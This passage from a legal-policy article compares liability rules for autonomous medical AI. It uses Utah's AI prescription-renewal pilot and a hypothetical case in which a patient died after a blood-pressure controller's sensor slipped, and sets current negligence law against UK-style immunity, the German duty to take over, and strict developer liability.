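| Company | Must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure itself, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm |
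| Doctor named on the prescription | Faces no state discipline merely for being named, if they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider |
| State agencies | Can require the company to cover claims against them that arise from the pilot |

The doctor's protection is close to the British immunity, but it covers only action by the state licensing division, so a patient can still sue. Awkwardly, a doctor keeps the protection by speaking to no one but may lose it by phoning a worried patient or answering a pharmacist's question. The state could fix this by protecting the doctor from discipline for the AI's decision and judging the doctor's conversations separately.

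The terms for handing cases back are more sensible. The AI must stop and pass a case to a person if, for example, the patient's condition seems to be worsening. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing back fewer cases.

Nobody knows yet how well these arrangements would protect a patient. A self-insured company can pay claims only from its own funds. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, because courts have rarely considered the question. She also notes that most of the drugs are low risk, so an insurer's willingness to cover them is little evidence that one would cover norepinephrine.

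The pilot has also produced little evidence about the AI working alone. About three months after launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then. But Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board urged the office in April to suspend the pilot. The pilot's first term ends this month, and the office can extend it.

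### The blood-pressure case under four rules

The table applies four rules to the case of the patient who died after the pressure sensor slipped. For the British rule, it assumes that the developer is the named organisation and that its insurer pays the family. For strict liability, it assumes the family must show only that the controller's dosing caused the death. A weaker form of strict liability would also require them to prove a defect.

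| | Current negligence law | UK-style immunity | German duty to act on the obvious | Strict developer liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** two minutes' notice | Nurse liable if the delay was unreasonable and a faster response would probably have saved the patient | Nurse protected, because the request was not a proper one. Developer's insurer pays | Nurse liable for an inexcusable delay, if it caused the death | Developer pays |
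| **B:** no notice | Nurse not liable. Family must prove that the controller was defective | Nurse protected. Developer's insurer pays | Nurse not liable. Family needs another claim | Developer pays |
| **C:** silent failure | Uncertain: depends on whether a competent nurse would have checked the sensor | Nurse protected. Developer's insurer pays | Nurse probably not liable, because the signs were not obvious | Developer pays |

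In version A, two minutes is just long enough for the nurse to take control, which took 100 seconds in the earlier timing. But the request still fails the British test, because the machine has to keep the patient safe while it waits and the patient's pressure is already 50. The nurse therefore keeps the immunity, even if they hear the alarm and finish some paperwork before responding.

That is too generous, and the German rule is better. It requires a driver to take over without delay, which in German law means without culpable delay. Under that rule, the nurse who finished the paperwork would be at fault, but one who was busy saving another patient would not.

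The nurse in version B has a good defence under all four rules, but the rules differ in how the family gets paid. The German duty provides no compensation by itself, so it matters that German road law also makes the vehicle's keeper pay. The nearest medical equivalent of the keeper is the hospital, so copying both rules would lead to something like enterprise liability, but without the need to prove negligence.

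In version C, negligence law and the German rule both depend on what the nurse should have noticed, but they set different standards. Negligence law holds the nurse to what a competent nurse would have checked, while the German rule requires action only when the problem is obvious. A gap of 10 mmHg between the cuff and the sensor might be enough to win a negligence claim, but it probably isn't obvious. If the cuff had read 35 and the patient had been grey and cold, the nurse would probably lose under both rules. The British immunity would still protect the nurse, which is a strong reason not to copy it unchanged.

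Strict developer liability helps the family but doesn't protect the nurse by itself. The family could still sue the nurse, and the developer could try to recover money from the hospital by arguing that the nurse should have checked the sensor. A licensing body could also investigate the nurse.

Combining these rules would probably be best for machines that control a treatment by themselves. The developer would be strictly liable to the patient. The nurse would be liable only for ignoring a takeover request or an obvious danger, or for skipping a scheduled check of the patient or the sensor. The hospital would stay liable for its own decisions. Otherwise it could install a controller, give each nurse more patients and leave the developer to pay for any resulting deaths.
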